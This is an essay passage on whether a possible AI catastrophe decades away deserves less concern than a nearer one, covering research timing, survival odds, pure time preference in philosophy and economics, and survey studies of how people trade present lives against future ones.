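| Early-work share of a year of training others | 0.005% | 0.014% |
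| Value of the research, in millionths | 9.9 | 0.33 |
| Value of the training, in millionths | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Even without discounting, the later date makes research about 30 times less valuable. A factor of seven comes from other people doing more work, and the rest comes in roughly equal parts from the lower probability and the risk of studying the wrong systems. But training others is worth slightly more against the later danger than against the near one. That result depends on training yielding ten extra years of research. If it yielded only two, its value at the later date would fall to 1.3 millionths, still four times the value of doing the research now.

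### The chance of living to see it

Another reason for a purely self-interested person to care less about a distant disaster is that she may be dead by then. How much less depends mainly on her age. The next table assumes no medical progress and a death rate of 0.07% a year at age 30 that doubles every eight years, roughly the pattern among adults in rich countries. A national life table would give slightly different figures.

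| Age now | Alive in 5 years | Alive in 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.6% | 85% |
| 65 | 91% | 4% |

For the 30-year-old, moving the disaster from 5 to 35 years away reduces its importance by only 14%, as much as a discount rate of 0.5% a year would. For the 65-year-old, it reduces the importance by a factor of 25, equivalent to a rate of about 11%. Self-interest could therefore explain a pensioner's lack of concern about a disaster in 2061, but not a healthy young adult's.

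It also explains much less if the pensioner cares about anyone younger. Her five-year-old grandson would be 40 when the disaster came. Whether people favour benefits within their own lifetimes is a separate question.

### When nobody knows the date

The worked example assumes the date is known, which makes waiting look safer than it is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, dropped that assumption in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. He argued that only people working now can prepare for the early scenario, while many people will have the chance to work on the later one.

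His first model assumes that every doubling of the total work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work then matters less the more work there will be in total. The value of work on early AI, relative to work on late AI, is the product of three ratios:

**relative value = relative probability × relative usefulness of today's work × (total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is early)**

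Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates and took the medians, which were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3. By these estimates, an extra year of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as a year on the late one, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, so that the total keeps growing exponentially. It replaces the last two ratios with one, the work already done on the late scenario divided by the work already done on the early one. The median estimate of this ratio was 3. The product of the ratios is then 0.66, which favours the late scenario by a factor of about 1.5.

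These are guesses by five to eight people from one institute, and they disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt said he would hesitate to take the results at face value. He concluded more modestly that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other, and that people may be neglecting the early scenario.

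Newer forecasts strengthen his case. Those from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI within 20 years and a little under one in two for the 50 years after that, a ratio of about 0.7. With that ratio, work on early AI comes out ahead by a factor of about 10 in the first model and about 2 in the second, although the other medians date from 2015 and may have changed too. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord also argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when advanced AI will arrive and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

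So Ben's calm is only partly justified. If he knew advanced AI was fifty years away, he could reasonably worry less to the extent that he expected people to use the time well, and he could leave most of the detailed technical research to people who will know what the systems look like. He would still have good reason to pay for training researchers or support early-warning systems, and to start preparing much sooner if he thought it might take forty years. If fifty years is only his best guess, some people also need to work now on the systems that could exist much sooner, because nobody will be able to do that work later.

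## Whether lateness itself makes harm count for less

Suppose Ben decides that none of the practical reasons for waiting applies to advanced AI, but still thinks a disaster in 2061 deserves less concern than the same disaster in 2031, just because it would come later. This is called pure time preference, and it lowers the weight (w) he gives the harm. Philosophers have attacked it since the nineteenth century, while many economists defend it. It can explain a large fall in concern only if the yearly discount is large, and almost none of its defenders support a large one.

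### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually discount money, and much of that discounting has nothing to do with pure time preference. Their standard formula is the Ramsey rule, which comes from a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

**discount rate = pure time preference + growth rate × the rate at which extra consumption loses value**

The last term describes how quickly an extra pound becomes less useful as people get richer. If it is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If it is 1.5, the extra pound is worth about a third as much.

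In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the Stanford economist Kenneth Arrow tentatively put pure time preference at 1% a year and used 1.5 for the rule's last term. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the rule gives 1% + 2% × 1.5 = 4%. Three of the four percentage points come from growth and would remain even if Arrow gave every generation equal weight, because saving for the future would still take money from poorer people and give it to richer ones.

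Growth is a good reason to spend less on making future people slightly richer, but a high income doesn't make someone's death a smaller loss. An official who applied the 4% rate to deaths would count a death in 2056 as 31% of a death today, or as 74% using only the 1% for pure time preference. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017) points out in *Discounting for Public Policy* that the standard framework deals with small changes in consumption, and human extinction is far from a small change.

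Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, thought this kind of confusion was common. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he examined the widespread belief that governments may care less about the more remote effects of their policies. He returned to it in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and in a 1992 essay with the economist Tyler Cowen. Parfit and Cowen argued that people defend discounting by appealing to uncertainty, economic growth and opportunity cost (what the money could earn elsewhere), but wrongly treat these separate reasons as grounds for discounting lateness itself.

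The reasons for giving later harm less weight don't always get stronger with time. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2056 more confidently than anyone can predict next month's weather. Future people could be poorer than people today. A government could invest money instead of spending it to prevent a harm, and later have enough to compensate the victims, but only if it actually invests the money and the victims are alive to receive it. A single yearly discount rate that combines these reasons will give the wrong answer whenever one of them doesn't apply.

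### The case for treating all times alike

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, held that the value of a person's happiness doesn't depend on when they live. Ramsey agreed, calling the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and saying it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Arrow recounts that the English economist Arthur Pigou blamed such discounting on a defect in our "telescopic faculty", and that another English economist, Roy Harrod, called pure time preference a "polite expression for rapacity".

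Greaves illustrates the argument behind these remarks by asking whether the value of curing a headache could depend on the year, if the sufferer and her situation stay the same. It seems obvious that it could not. One doesn't have to be a utilitarian to think so. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen says that John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also rejected pure time preference (which economists write as the Greek letter delta).

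Critics often add examples that cover very long periods. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today would outweigh 39 billion deaths in 500 years. Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Some governments already reject such conclusions in practice. Arrow notes that rules on nuclear waste have required a very low chance of leaks over the next ten thousand years. That makes sense only if officials hardly discount at all, since even a modest rate gives almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away.

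These examples are less useful for judging a delay of 30 years. Someone could accept that a steady 5% discount rate is absurd over five centuries and propose one that starts at 5% and then falls to zero. A critic would need the headache argument, or something like it, to show that this person is also wrong about 2056.

Greaves gives two further arguments that do work over short periods. In one, a woman named Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected. Yet under pure time preference, the world in which she lives later can still count as the worse of the two.

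Greaves's other argument is about regret. Suppose a planner gives deaths in 2056 a tenth of the weight of deaths in 2026, and so lets five people die in 2056 to save one now. She can predict that in 2056 she will see the two years as equally important and think she made the wrong choice, even though she will have learned nothing new. If she knows today that she will regret the decision only because time has passed, it is hard to see why she should make it.

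This argument works better for a person than for a society. Mogensen points out that if one person believes something and another denies it, neither is being inconsistent. By 2056 many of the people who made the decision will be dead, and it will be judged by others, who may have good reasons to care about different people.

### The burden on the present

Arrow found it reasonable to treat all generations alike but couldn't accept what doing so seemed to require. Creta and Hammond distinguish two arguments in his lectures. The "strong" one is that refusing to discount leads to a logical inconsistency, and the "weak" one is that it demands too much sacrifice from people now.

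For the weak argument, Arrow considered an economy that lasts forever with a constant return on capital. If each 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of extra consumption by about 1.5%, and every generation counts equally, the best plan is to save two-thirds of income, whatever the return is. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that pure time preference must be above zero.

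His own rate of 1% doesn't relieve the strain by much, however. In the same model, the best share of income to save is

**share saved = (1 − pure time preference ÷ return on capital) ÷ rate at which extra consumption loses value**

If capital earns 5% a year, a pure rate of 1% lowers the best share of income to save from 67% to 53%, and a pure rate of 3.5% lowers it to 20%. Economists can also lower the share without any pure time preference, by assuming that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. According to Greaves, studies of people's insurance choices suggest a rate between 2 and 4 for this loss of value. At 3, the best plan is to save a third of income, even if all generations count equally. Greaves adds that assuming more technical progress would also lower the share.

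A more basic problem with using a discount rate to protect the present is that it confuses how much later lives matter with how much people must give up for them. A man can believe that a stranger's child matters as much as his own without having a duty to sell his house to save that child. Similarly, people today could say that later lives matter just as much and still refuse to give up two-thirds of their income. If the worry is that morality is too demanding, it makes more sense to limit what anyone has to give up than to use a discount rate, which would also lead people to ignore a distant catastrophe they could prevent cheaply.

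The strong argument depends on the future being endless. Suppose the present generation can give up one unit of well-being so that every later generation gains a thousandth of a unit, forever. The gains match the loss after a thousand generations, then keep growing without limit. Even gains of a millionth would eventually exceed the loss. So if all generations count equally, the present generation should accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny permanent gain. With a pure discount rate of 1% per generation, the endless gains of a thousandth add up to only a tenth of a unit, so the sacrifice is not worthwhile.

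An endless future also makes totals hard to compare. The total is infinite whether every generation has a well-being of 1 or 2, although the second future is plainly better. Discounting makes both totals finite, and the second is then twice the first.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that the difficulty goes beyond adding up. As Arrow summarises the result, a way of ranking endless futures must give more weight to earlier periods if it meets two conditions: tiny changes to a future never make its ranking jump, and improving one period without making any other worse always counts as an improvement. Peter Diamond proved a related result in 1965.

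These are real mathematical results, but they do little to justify Ben's calm. Some theorists reject the condition about tiny changes. Others reply that humanity will die out eventually, so the future isn't endless. The economist Partha Dasgupta replies that any rate above zero avoids the problem, however small it is, and Greaves considers this perhaps the most powerful reply for practical purposes. At a rate of a millionth of a percent a year, a harm 30 years away would keep 99.99997% of its weight.

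### Caring more about people who are closer

A more promising defence appeals to family ties. Most people think parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and that this doesn't imply strangers have a lower moral status. Mogensen argues that the same can hold between generations. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and the tie weakens with each further step. People may therefore give less weight to each later generation because of the weaker relationship, not the date.

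Parfit had raised two objections to this idea, one of which was that he thought special relationships make no difference when deciding whether to inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but a father would have a much stronger reason not to if that one person were his child.

Parfit also objected that the discount rate would have to fall towards zero, because a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this and uses it to limit how far a descendant's weight can fall. Discounting by 1.5% a year for 500 years would be acceptable only to someone who valued a gain to one of his own people above the same gain to 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks that is too much clan loyalty and suggests that the weight should never drop below about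 1/500. At 8% a year, it would drop below that after 81 years, when many of today's children will still be alive.

Mogensen argues that family ties can be a basis for public policy, even though most future people will be strangers to any particular person, because some decisions belong to humanity as a whole. He includes decisions about risks from AI among these. Suppose two mothers can save two of three drowning children only by working together, and each has one child in the water. Together they have most reason to save their own two, even though neither has a special reason to care about the other's child. In the same way, all the people alive now may together have a special reason to care about the next generation, because everyone in it will be the child of someone alive now or recently dead.

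Partiality toward people close to us gives little reason to worry less about harm 30 years away. A woman who has a daughter in 2026 will have a 30-year-old daughter in 2056, and perhaps grandchildren. Her family ties to the people of 2056 may be stronger than her ties to the people of 2031. Mogensen notes that ordinary morality lets a parent value her own child hundreds of times more than a stranger, but even partiality that strong would justify a steep fall in concern over 30 years only if the people harmed in 2056 were mostly strangers to those alive now.

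Arrow appealed to a different form of partiality. He suggested that each generation may give extra weight to its own well-being but should treat all later generations alike. On this view, harm to later generations counts for less than harm to our own, but further delay makes no difference. This can't explain why someone would care less about people born in 2080 than about people born in 2050.

People may be responding to something other than time itself. In experiments, the preference for early pleasures and late pains weakens or disappears when the pleasures and pains are someone else's. People want things soon partly because waiting is unpleasant. A child who can't bear to wait for Christmas may ask to go to bed early because the wait feels shorter asleep, even though the morning comes no sooner. Nobody has to wait for what happens after their own death, so such impatience can't explain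 a lack of concern about future generations.

Social distance explains more naturally than lateness why people care less about harm in the far future. Cleopatra might well have preferred her dessert to the life of a peasant two thousand years later, but it is hard to believe she would have cared more about a peasant in 1526 than about one in 2026, since both would have been equally foreign to her. She might have made an exception for a future queen of Egypt, however late the queen was born. If people in general are like this, it is more charitable to say that they favour those they feel close to, which is familiar and sometimes defensible, than to say that they care about dates for their own sake. Experiments are needed to settle which description fits better.

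This also weakens a democratic defence of discounting that Greaves describes, in which a government should respect its citizens' preferences, and citizens do discount the future. A government that set its rate by watching how a citizen saves and spends would be measuring her impatience for things like her own holiday, not her opinion about how much other people's deaths should count.

The economist John Quiggin (2012), in *"Future generations" are already here*, objects to contrasting present and future generations, because they overlap. He calculates that with a pure discount rate of 3% and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people aged 50 or more counts for twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, even though all three generations may be alive at once. Quiggin regards this as a decisive argument against any utilitarian who wants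 to discount future well-being, since utilitarians are supposed to value everyone alive equally.

The twofold and fourfold gaps depend on counting whole lives from birth. As a reader of Quiggin's post objected, a decision made today affects only the years people have left, and a 25-year-old has more left than a 50-year-old. Discounted at 3% a year, 50 remaining years are still worth about one and a half times as much as 25. Discounting from today also gives people's well-being in 2056 the same weight, whatever their age.

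Quiggin's main point holds despite the objection. Probably more than half of the people who will be alive in 2056 have already been born, so Ben can't treat a disaster that year as a problem for people who don't exist yet. A girl who is five now would be 35, and if Ben gives her death less weight because it comes later, he is discounting the death of someone he could meet today.

### How steep the rate would have to be

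*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence on which rates experts favour. In 2014, Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 researchers who had published on discounting in leading economics journals and asked them to recommend values for judging public projects with effects more than a century away. Of these, 180 recommended a rate of pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% a year and the mean was 1.1%. About 38% recommended 0.1% or less, and the highest answer was 8%. Drupp and colleagues concluded they could not confirm the "broad consensus" for a rate near zero that the UN's climate panel had reported.

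The disagreement matters much less over 30 years than over 300. The table shows how much weight a harm keeps if it comes 30 years later.

| Yearly rate | Source of the rate | Weight left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Most common expert answer | 100% |
| 0.1% | The economist Nicholas Stern | 97% |
| 0.5% | Median expert answer | 86% |
| 1% | Arrow | 74% |
| 1.5% | The economist William Nordhaus | 64% |
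| 3% | Quiggin's example, which he rejects | 41% |
| 8% | Highest expert answer | 10% |

Stern thought later lives matter just as much as present ones. He included the 0.1% for the chance each year that humanity dies out for a reason other than climate change, so it isn't really pure time preference. His dispute with Nordhaus dominated the economics of climate change after 2006, because their overall discount rates of 1.4% and about 4.5% imply very different policies over a century or two. Yet even at Nordhaus's pure rate, a harm in 2056 has almost two-thirds of the weight of the same harm today.

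The pure rate would have to be almost 8% a year for the weight to fall tenfold in 30 years. Only the highest answer in the survey reaches that. Over the century that Drupp and colleagues asked about, a rate of 8% would make 2,200 deaths in 2126 count the same as one death now. The survey asked for a single long-term value, so an expert who thinks the rate should fall over time might want a higher one for the first 30 years. But none of the main arguments for pure time preference supports anything close to 8%. Arrow, who thought the case for a positive rate was very strong, settled on about 1%.

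Philosophers who specialise in discounting don't seem to want a steep rate either. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) report in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* that, as a group, these philosophers strongly support an overall discount rate of 2%. There were only 29 of them, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. An overall rate of 2% also doesn't require any pure time preference, since consumption growth of 2% a year is enough to produce it if each 1% rise in consumption makes extra consumption worth about 1% less.

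Governments have used discount rates high enough to produce a tenfold fall, but for a different purpose. From 1972 the official American rate for public investments was 10%, which leaves a benefit 30 years away with less than 6% of its value. Officials based the rate on what companies earned on their capital, which has no bearing on whether a death in 2056 is less bad than a death today. They lowered it to 7% in 1992. Arrow thought such rates were indefensible even as estimates of what investments earn, because short-term government debt, which is practically riskless, had returned only about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978.

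Pure time preference is therefore a minor reason to worry less about a disaster 30 years further off, at any of the rates its main defenders recommend. At Arrow's 1%, preventing the later disaster is about a quarter less valuable. In the earlier example of AI arriving in 5 or 35 years, the practical reasons for waiting made a year of research about 30 times less valuable without any discounting. If Ben's concern falls tenfold because of lateness alone, he is discounting far more steeply than Arrow or Nordhaus thought reasonable.

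## How people trade lives now against lives later

When surveyed, many people discount later lives about as steeply as Ben would have to. In the early 1990s, three economists asked Americans to choose between saving lives now and saving more lives later, and the typical respondent valued saving one life today about as much as saving six in 25 years. Researchers who later changed the question got very different answers, some of which imply no discounting at all. The surveys can show how much of the preference for the present is about time itself, which is a separate question from whether that preference is justified.

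### One life today for six in 25 years

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) describe three telephone surveys that together reached about 3,000 households in 1990 and 1991. In the basic version, the interviewer said that without new controls, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government could afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. Program A would save 100 lives now, and Program B would save 200 lives in 25 years. People who chose A usually then heard a better offer for B, and people who chose B heard a worse one. For other respondents, the delay was 5, 10, 50 or 100 years instead of 25.

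Cropper and colleagues asked respondents to choose between a programme that saved lives now and one that saved lives later, rather than to name an exchange rate. They varied the number of later lives between respondents and looked for the number at which half would choose each programme. With a 25-year delay, 51% still chose to save lives now when the later programme saved five times as many, and the even split came at about six times as many.

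If N lives in T years are worth one life today, each later life has a weight of 1/N. The discount rate that produces this weight is

**yearly rate = ln(N) ÷ T**

where ln is the natural logarithm. For six lives in 25 years, that is 1.79 ÷ 25, or 7.2% a year. Cropper and colleagues get 7.4% because their median was slightly above six. (The formula assumes that discounting builds up continuously, so it gives slightly lower rates than the once-a-year formula used earlier.)

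| Delay in years | Later lives worth one life today | Implied yearly rate | Weight of a later life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% | 33% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% | 16% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% | 9% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% | 2% |

The study's introduction gives an annual discount rate of 3.4% for the 100-year horizon, but ln(44) ÷ 100 is 3.8%, which is also the median in its results table. The 3.4% figure matches the average of a bell curve the economists fitted to the answers.

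The yearly rate at which people discount later lives falls as the delay grows. People wanted 11 lives saved in 50 years in exchange for one saved today. At the five-year rate of 16.8%, they would have wanted about 4,400. A life loses more than half its weight over the first five years of delay and then only about 3.5% a year over the next 45, although this comparison mixes answers from different surveys. Cropper and colleagues also tried a curve on which the rate is inversely proportional to the delay. On that curve every doubling of the delay has the same effect, so going from one year to two matters as much as going from 50 to 100.

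Responses varied widely around the medians. About 38% of respondents would rather save 100 people now than 4,000 in 25 years, while about 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. Of those asked about a ten-year delay, 12% said they would never choose the later programme, however many people it saved. No discount rate describes this last group, who seem to be following a rule, perhaps to rescue whoever is in danger now.

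### The reasons people gave

Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose to save lives now why they did so. In the survey with delays of 25 and 50 years, the most common answer, given by 32%, was that one should live day by day. 31% said technical progress would provide other ways to save the later victims, 15% said the future was uncertain, and 6.5% said the life they saved might be their own or a relative's.

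Only the last of these sounds much like pure time preference. Expecting progress is a practical reason of the kind Ng or Hanson might give. The interviewer had said that Program B would save a definite number of lives, but many respondents apparently found it more believable that doctors might be able to cure the cancers that pollution causes, and answered on that basis. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that people who cited progress may not have answered the question the researchers meant to ask.

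Subtracting these reasons can't give a corrected rate. People who sometimes chose the later programme didn't have to explain their answers, and some of those who did have to may have thought of a reason only after choosing.

Respondents also seem to have treated lives somewhat like money. Those in the national survey chose between a $10,000 lottery prize now and a larger one later, and their median discount rate over five years was 20%, not far above the 16.8% for lives. People who always took the money at once also discounted lives more. Discount rates for lives were about 20% lower among people who had not yet been asked about the lottery. Thinking about a prize shouldn't change a settled view of how much a death in 2001 matters, so some respondents may not have had one.

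### Asking about generations

In a review of discount rate estimates, Frederick and colleagues called the variation between studies "spectacular". Shane Frederick later put different versions of the life-saving question to 401 people. The answers depended heavily on the version, and many versions showed no preference for the present generation over later ones. In one version, described in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017), respondents could save 300 lives in their own generation, or 100 each in their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. About 80% chose the equal split.

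Graham and colleagues then tried something similar on a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults. One group chose between three health policies that would each start the next year, run for 30 years and cost the same. The table shows the lives each would save, in millions.

| Policy | Own generation | Children's generation | Grandchildren's generation | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
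| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13% |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 26% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 54% |

The other 8% had no preference. All three policies save six million lives, so anyone who simply adds up lives and gives later generations even slightly less weight should choose A, but few people did.

Graham and colleagues worried that people were choosing C because equal shares look fair, without thinking about future lives. So they gave another group of respondents a version of C that saved one million lives in the first generation, two million in the second and three million in the third. Support for A rose to 23%, but 51% still chose C. When the question was about preventing disastrous floods that damage homes and infrastructure, support for A was higher, at 29% in one version and 32% in the other.

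Taken literally, preferring the revised C to A means valuing a grandchild's life above the life of someone in one's own generation, a view that probably few people hold. Policy C kept about half the vote even though its contents had changed considerably, which suggests that many respondents picked whatever looked like a reasonable compromise. The survey is good evidence that most British adults don't want to favour themselves at their grandchildren's expense, but it doesn't reliably show the exact rate at which they trade present lives against future ones.

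The British question also isn't really about time, since many people in "your children's generation" are already alive and the phrase brings particular people to mind. The American surveys identified pollution victims only by date, with no connection to the respondent. Parenthood had opposite effects in the two countries. British respondents who had never had children were more likely than parents of older children to choose the policy that saved the most lives in their own generation. In the American surveys, people with children under 18 at home discounted lives more steeply over 25 years or longer, perhaps because their children would be adults by then. Both results make sense if parents were thinking about their own children.

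### Uncertainty and closeness

A person may prefer to save someone now because they doubt that a promise to save someone in 2126 will be kept. Law et al. (2024) tried to separate this doubt from the effect of distance in time by stating the chance of success for both options in six studies with 5,095 American participants.

In one study, participants chose between a 50% chance of saving one person today and a varying chance of saving one person in the future. The researchers raised the chance of saving the future person in steps of ten percentage points to find where each participant switched. On average, participants valued a 50% chance today as much as a 58.4% chance in 100 years or a 65.5% chance in 100,000 years. They gave a life in 100 years about 86% of the weight of a life today, which implies a discount rate of less than 0.2% a year. Respondents in the study by Cropper and colleagues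 had given a life in 100 years a weight of 2%.

Much of this contrast comes from which people the averages include. Law et al. could calculate a switching point only for people who switched exactly once, and only 154 of the 489 participants did so at every delay. Anyone who always chose to save lives now, however likely the later rescue, was therefore excluded. In the American telephone surveys, such people were included and helped push the median up.

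In another version of the task, which is harder to reconcile with any discount rate, participants chose between saving one person today and ten people in the future. Ten times as many lives should have made them accept a much smaller chance of success, but they still wanted a 51.8% chance of saving ten people in 100 years before giving up a 50% chance of saving one person now. That implies each later life counts for less than 10% of a present one, a discount rate of about 2.3% a year. It is much more likely that participants were not multiplying lives by probabilities than that the value of a life in 2124 fell by almost 90% when nine others were at stake with it.

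Doubt about whether present efforts can help seems to reduce concern for future generations. In a further experiment with 1,803 people, some read that experts were at best 10% certain that present efforts could reduce future risks, and the others read 90%. Those who read the higher figure felt about 0.2 standard deviations more obliged to help future generations, and they were also more supportive of legal reforms to protect them. The effect is small given how far apart the two figures are.

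Law et al. also tested the reverse, whether caring little about the future leads people to see it as uncertain, but their result doesn't settle the question. They had participants reflect on why future people matter, found no change in how certain participants felt, and concluded that indifference doesn't produce doubt. But the exercise increased concern by only 0.14 standard deviations. Even if the correlation between concern and certainty were entirely due to concern affecting certainty, an increase that small would have raised certainty by about 0.07 standard deviations, which would usually go undetected in a study of 1,098 people.

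People may care less about future people because they live later or because they are strangers, and the argument about Cleopatra's dessert left open which. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, compared the two explanations among 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. They measured how much less each student valued rewards that came later and people who were less close to them. Both tendencies predicted less concern for future generations, but valuing less close people less was the better predictor.

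This supports the view that people's lack of concern for future people is partly ordinary partiality towards those they know. But it is a correlation among students, and it doesn't show how much either habit contributes over a few decades. The difference matters for AI because people alive today have far closer ties to the victims of a disaster in 2076 than to the victims of one in 2276.

### Living to see the benefit

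Self-interest could also make people prefer earlier rescues, since a policy that saves lives in ten years might save the respondent. Someone who reasons this way should mind a delay from 10 to 30 years if she expects to die before the benefit comes, but should hardly care whether it comes in 65 or 100 years if she expects to be dead by then.

Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, looked for this sudden drop among 2,405 British adults, who repeatedly chose between pairs of policies that would save between 500 and 100,000 lives. Barnfield randomly varied the policies' cost, area and delay, and matched the possible delays to respondents' ages so that everyone judged some benefits that would arrive before their likely death and some that would arrive after it.

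People preferred earlier benefits, but he found no extra drop in support when the benefits would come after their own expected deaths. Among those aged 55 and over, moving the benefit from 10 to 30 years away lowered a policy's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. Moving it from 30 to 50 years away lowered that chance by another 9 points, although most of them would be dead in either case. Respondents aged 20 to 34 barely distinguished between delays of 50 and 65 years, although many could expect to die in between, and they minded the delay from 65 to 100 years much more. Parents and non-parents gave similar answers.

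People don't seem to judge public policies mainly by whether they will live to see the benefits. In the American surveys, 40% of respondents said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but these respondents were not significantly more likely than the others to choose saving lives now. There was a small sign of self-interest among older respondents, whose annual discount rates for delays of 25 years or longer were roughly 0.7 percentage points higher for each extra decade of age.

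Barnfield also found that the number of lives mattered more than the timing. People much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes. They were therefore not indifferent to the future, but they could still have been discounting it fairly steeply. Because 100,000 is 200 times 500, a person could discount at 5% a year for a century and still choose the larger number.

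### How far ahead concern reaches

Americans also say they care about people in the distant future. Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos, two psychologists who worked on the probability studies, described in The Conversation two surveys with a total of 1,000 American adults. On average, respondents extended at least some moral concern to about 28 future generations, or 700 years ahead. A separate group guessed that the average American's concern would end after 21 generations.

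These figures show when concern ends but not how quickly it declines. A person's concern could fall by 90% in the first 50 years and still not reach zero after 700. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, measures the decline in more detail. Participants rated their moral concern for the present generation and each of the next 50 on a scale from 0 to 3. About a fifth of participants hardly distinguished between near and distant generations on a separate questionnaire, and this group's average concern rating stayed above 1 for all 50. For everyone else, the average fell below 1 after the seventh generation, about 175 years ahead.

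Participants in that study could give every generation the highest score. In a supplementary study, Law and colleagues instead gave people 100 points of concern to divide between the present and the next 100 generations, and on average they gave more than half to the present. People are generous towards the future when they don't have to give the present less, but when they have to choose, they answer much more like Cropper and colleagues' respondents. The difference between rating a danger as concerning and giving it priority probably explains more of the conflict between these studies than any change in attitudes since 1991.

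### When everyone dies

An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, which would also prevent all later generations from existing. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people count that loss. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Almost everyone thinks the last is worst, so the more revealing question, which comes from Parfit, is whether the step from no deaths to 80% is worse than the step from 80% to 100%. The first step kills four times as many people, but only the second prevents later generations from existing.

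Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the second step was worse. A short reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future raised these shares to 50% and 39%. When the text said that survivors' descendants would have a future far better than the present, the shares rose to 77% and 67%.

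Most people therefore seem to judge extinction mainly by the deaths it would cause at the time, and to overlook later generations until someone mentions them. This is different from discounting, because someone who counts only those deaths will think extinction in 2076 is about as bad as extinction in 2031, since roughly as many people would die. Overlooking later generations makes extinction seem less exceptional at either date, but it gives no reason to worry less about the later one.

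Leaving out future generations is only one reason people give extinction a lower priority than many philosophers do. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans whose median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%. Their median answer for how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority was 30%. Yet 63% of the same sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the highest priority. Another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

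Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower the 30% threshold. Before asking about extinction, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to become the top priority, so that the much larger stakes of extinction would stand out. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in this group and 20% in the comparison group, but this group gave extinction no higher priority against other issues. If people don't calculate priorities from probability and size even with researchers' help, they probably don't calculate them from a discount rate either.

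### What the curves predict for AI

The next table shows how much weight people would give each death in an AI disaster, compared with a death today, if they treated those deaths like the ones in these surveys. Law et al. didn't ask about delays shorter than 100 years, so their columns assume a constant yearly rate over the first 100 years. If the rate is higher at first, as in the American surveys, the weights should be lower.

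| Years until the disaster | Cropper and colleagues | Law et al., ten later lives | Law et al., one later life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 89% | 99% |
| 25 | 16% | 56% | 96% |
| 50 | 9% | 31% | 93% |

An extra column for most of Graham and colleagues' respondents would show 100% in every row. The predictions for 50 years differ by a factor of ten, depending on how the researcher asked the question.

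Even the steepest of these curves explains only part of the gap between Ann and Ben. In the first column, a disaster in 50 years has about a fifth of the weight of one in five years. The 3% rate assumed for Ann and Ben discounts almost as much, and it produced a factor of just under four in a total gap of 38. Part of the fivefold difference comes from respondents who expected technical progress to save the later victims. Anyone who has already lowered p or e because there will be more time to prepare would therefore count that reason twice by also using the survey's weights.

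Technical progress may be less reassuring when it is the source of the danger. A respondent who trusts future doctors to treat the effects of pollution might not trust future engineers to control advanced AI, and her concern would then fall less with delay than the pollution surveys suggest. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* describes the "sign effect", in which people discount gains more than losses. Almost everyone would rather receive $5 today than in a year, but some people would also rather lose $5 today than later. This effect may also make concern about AI fall less with delay, because an AI disaster is plainly a loss, whereas a programme that saves lives sounds like a gain.

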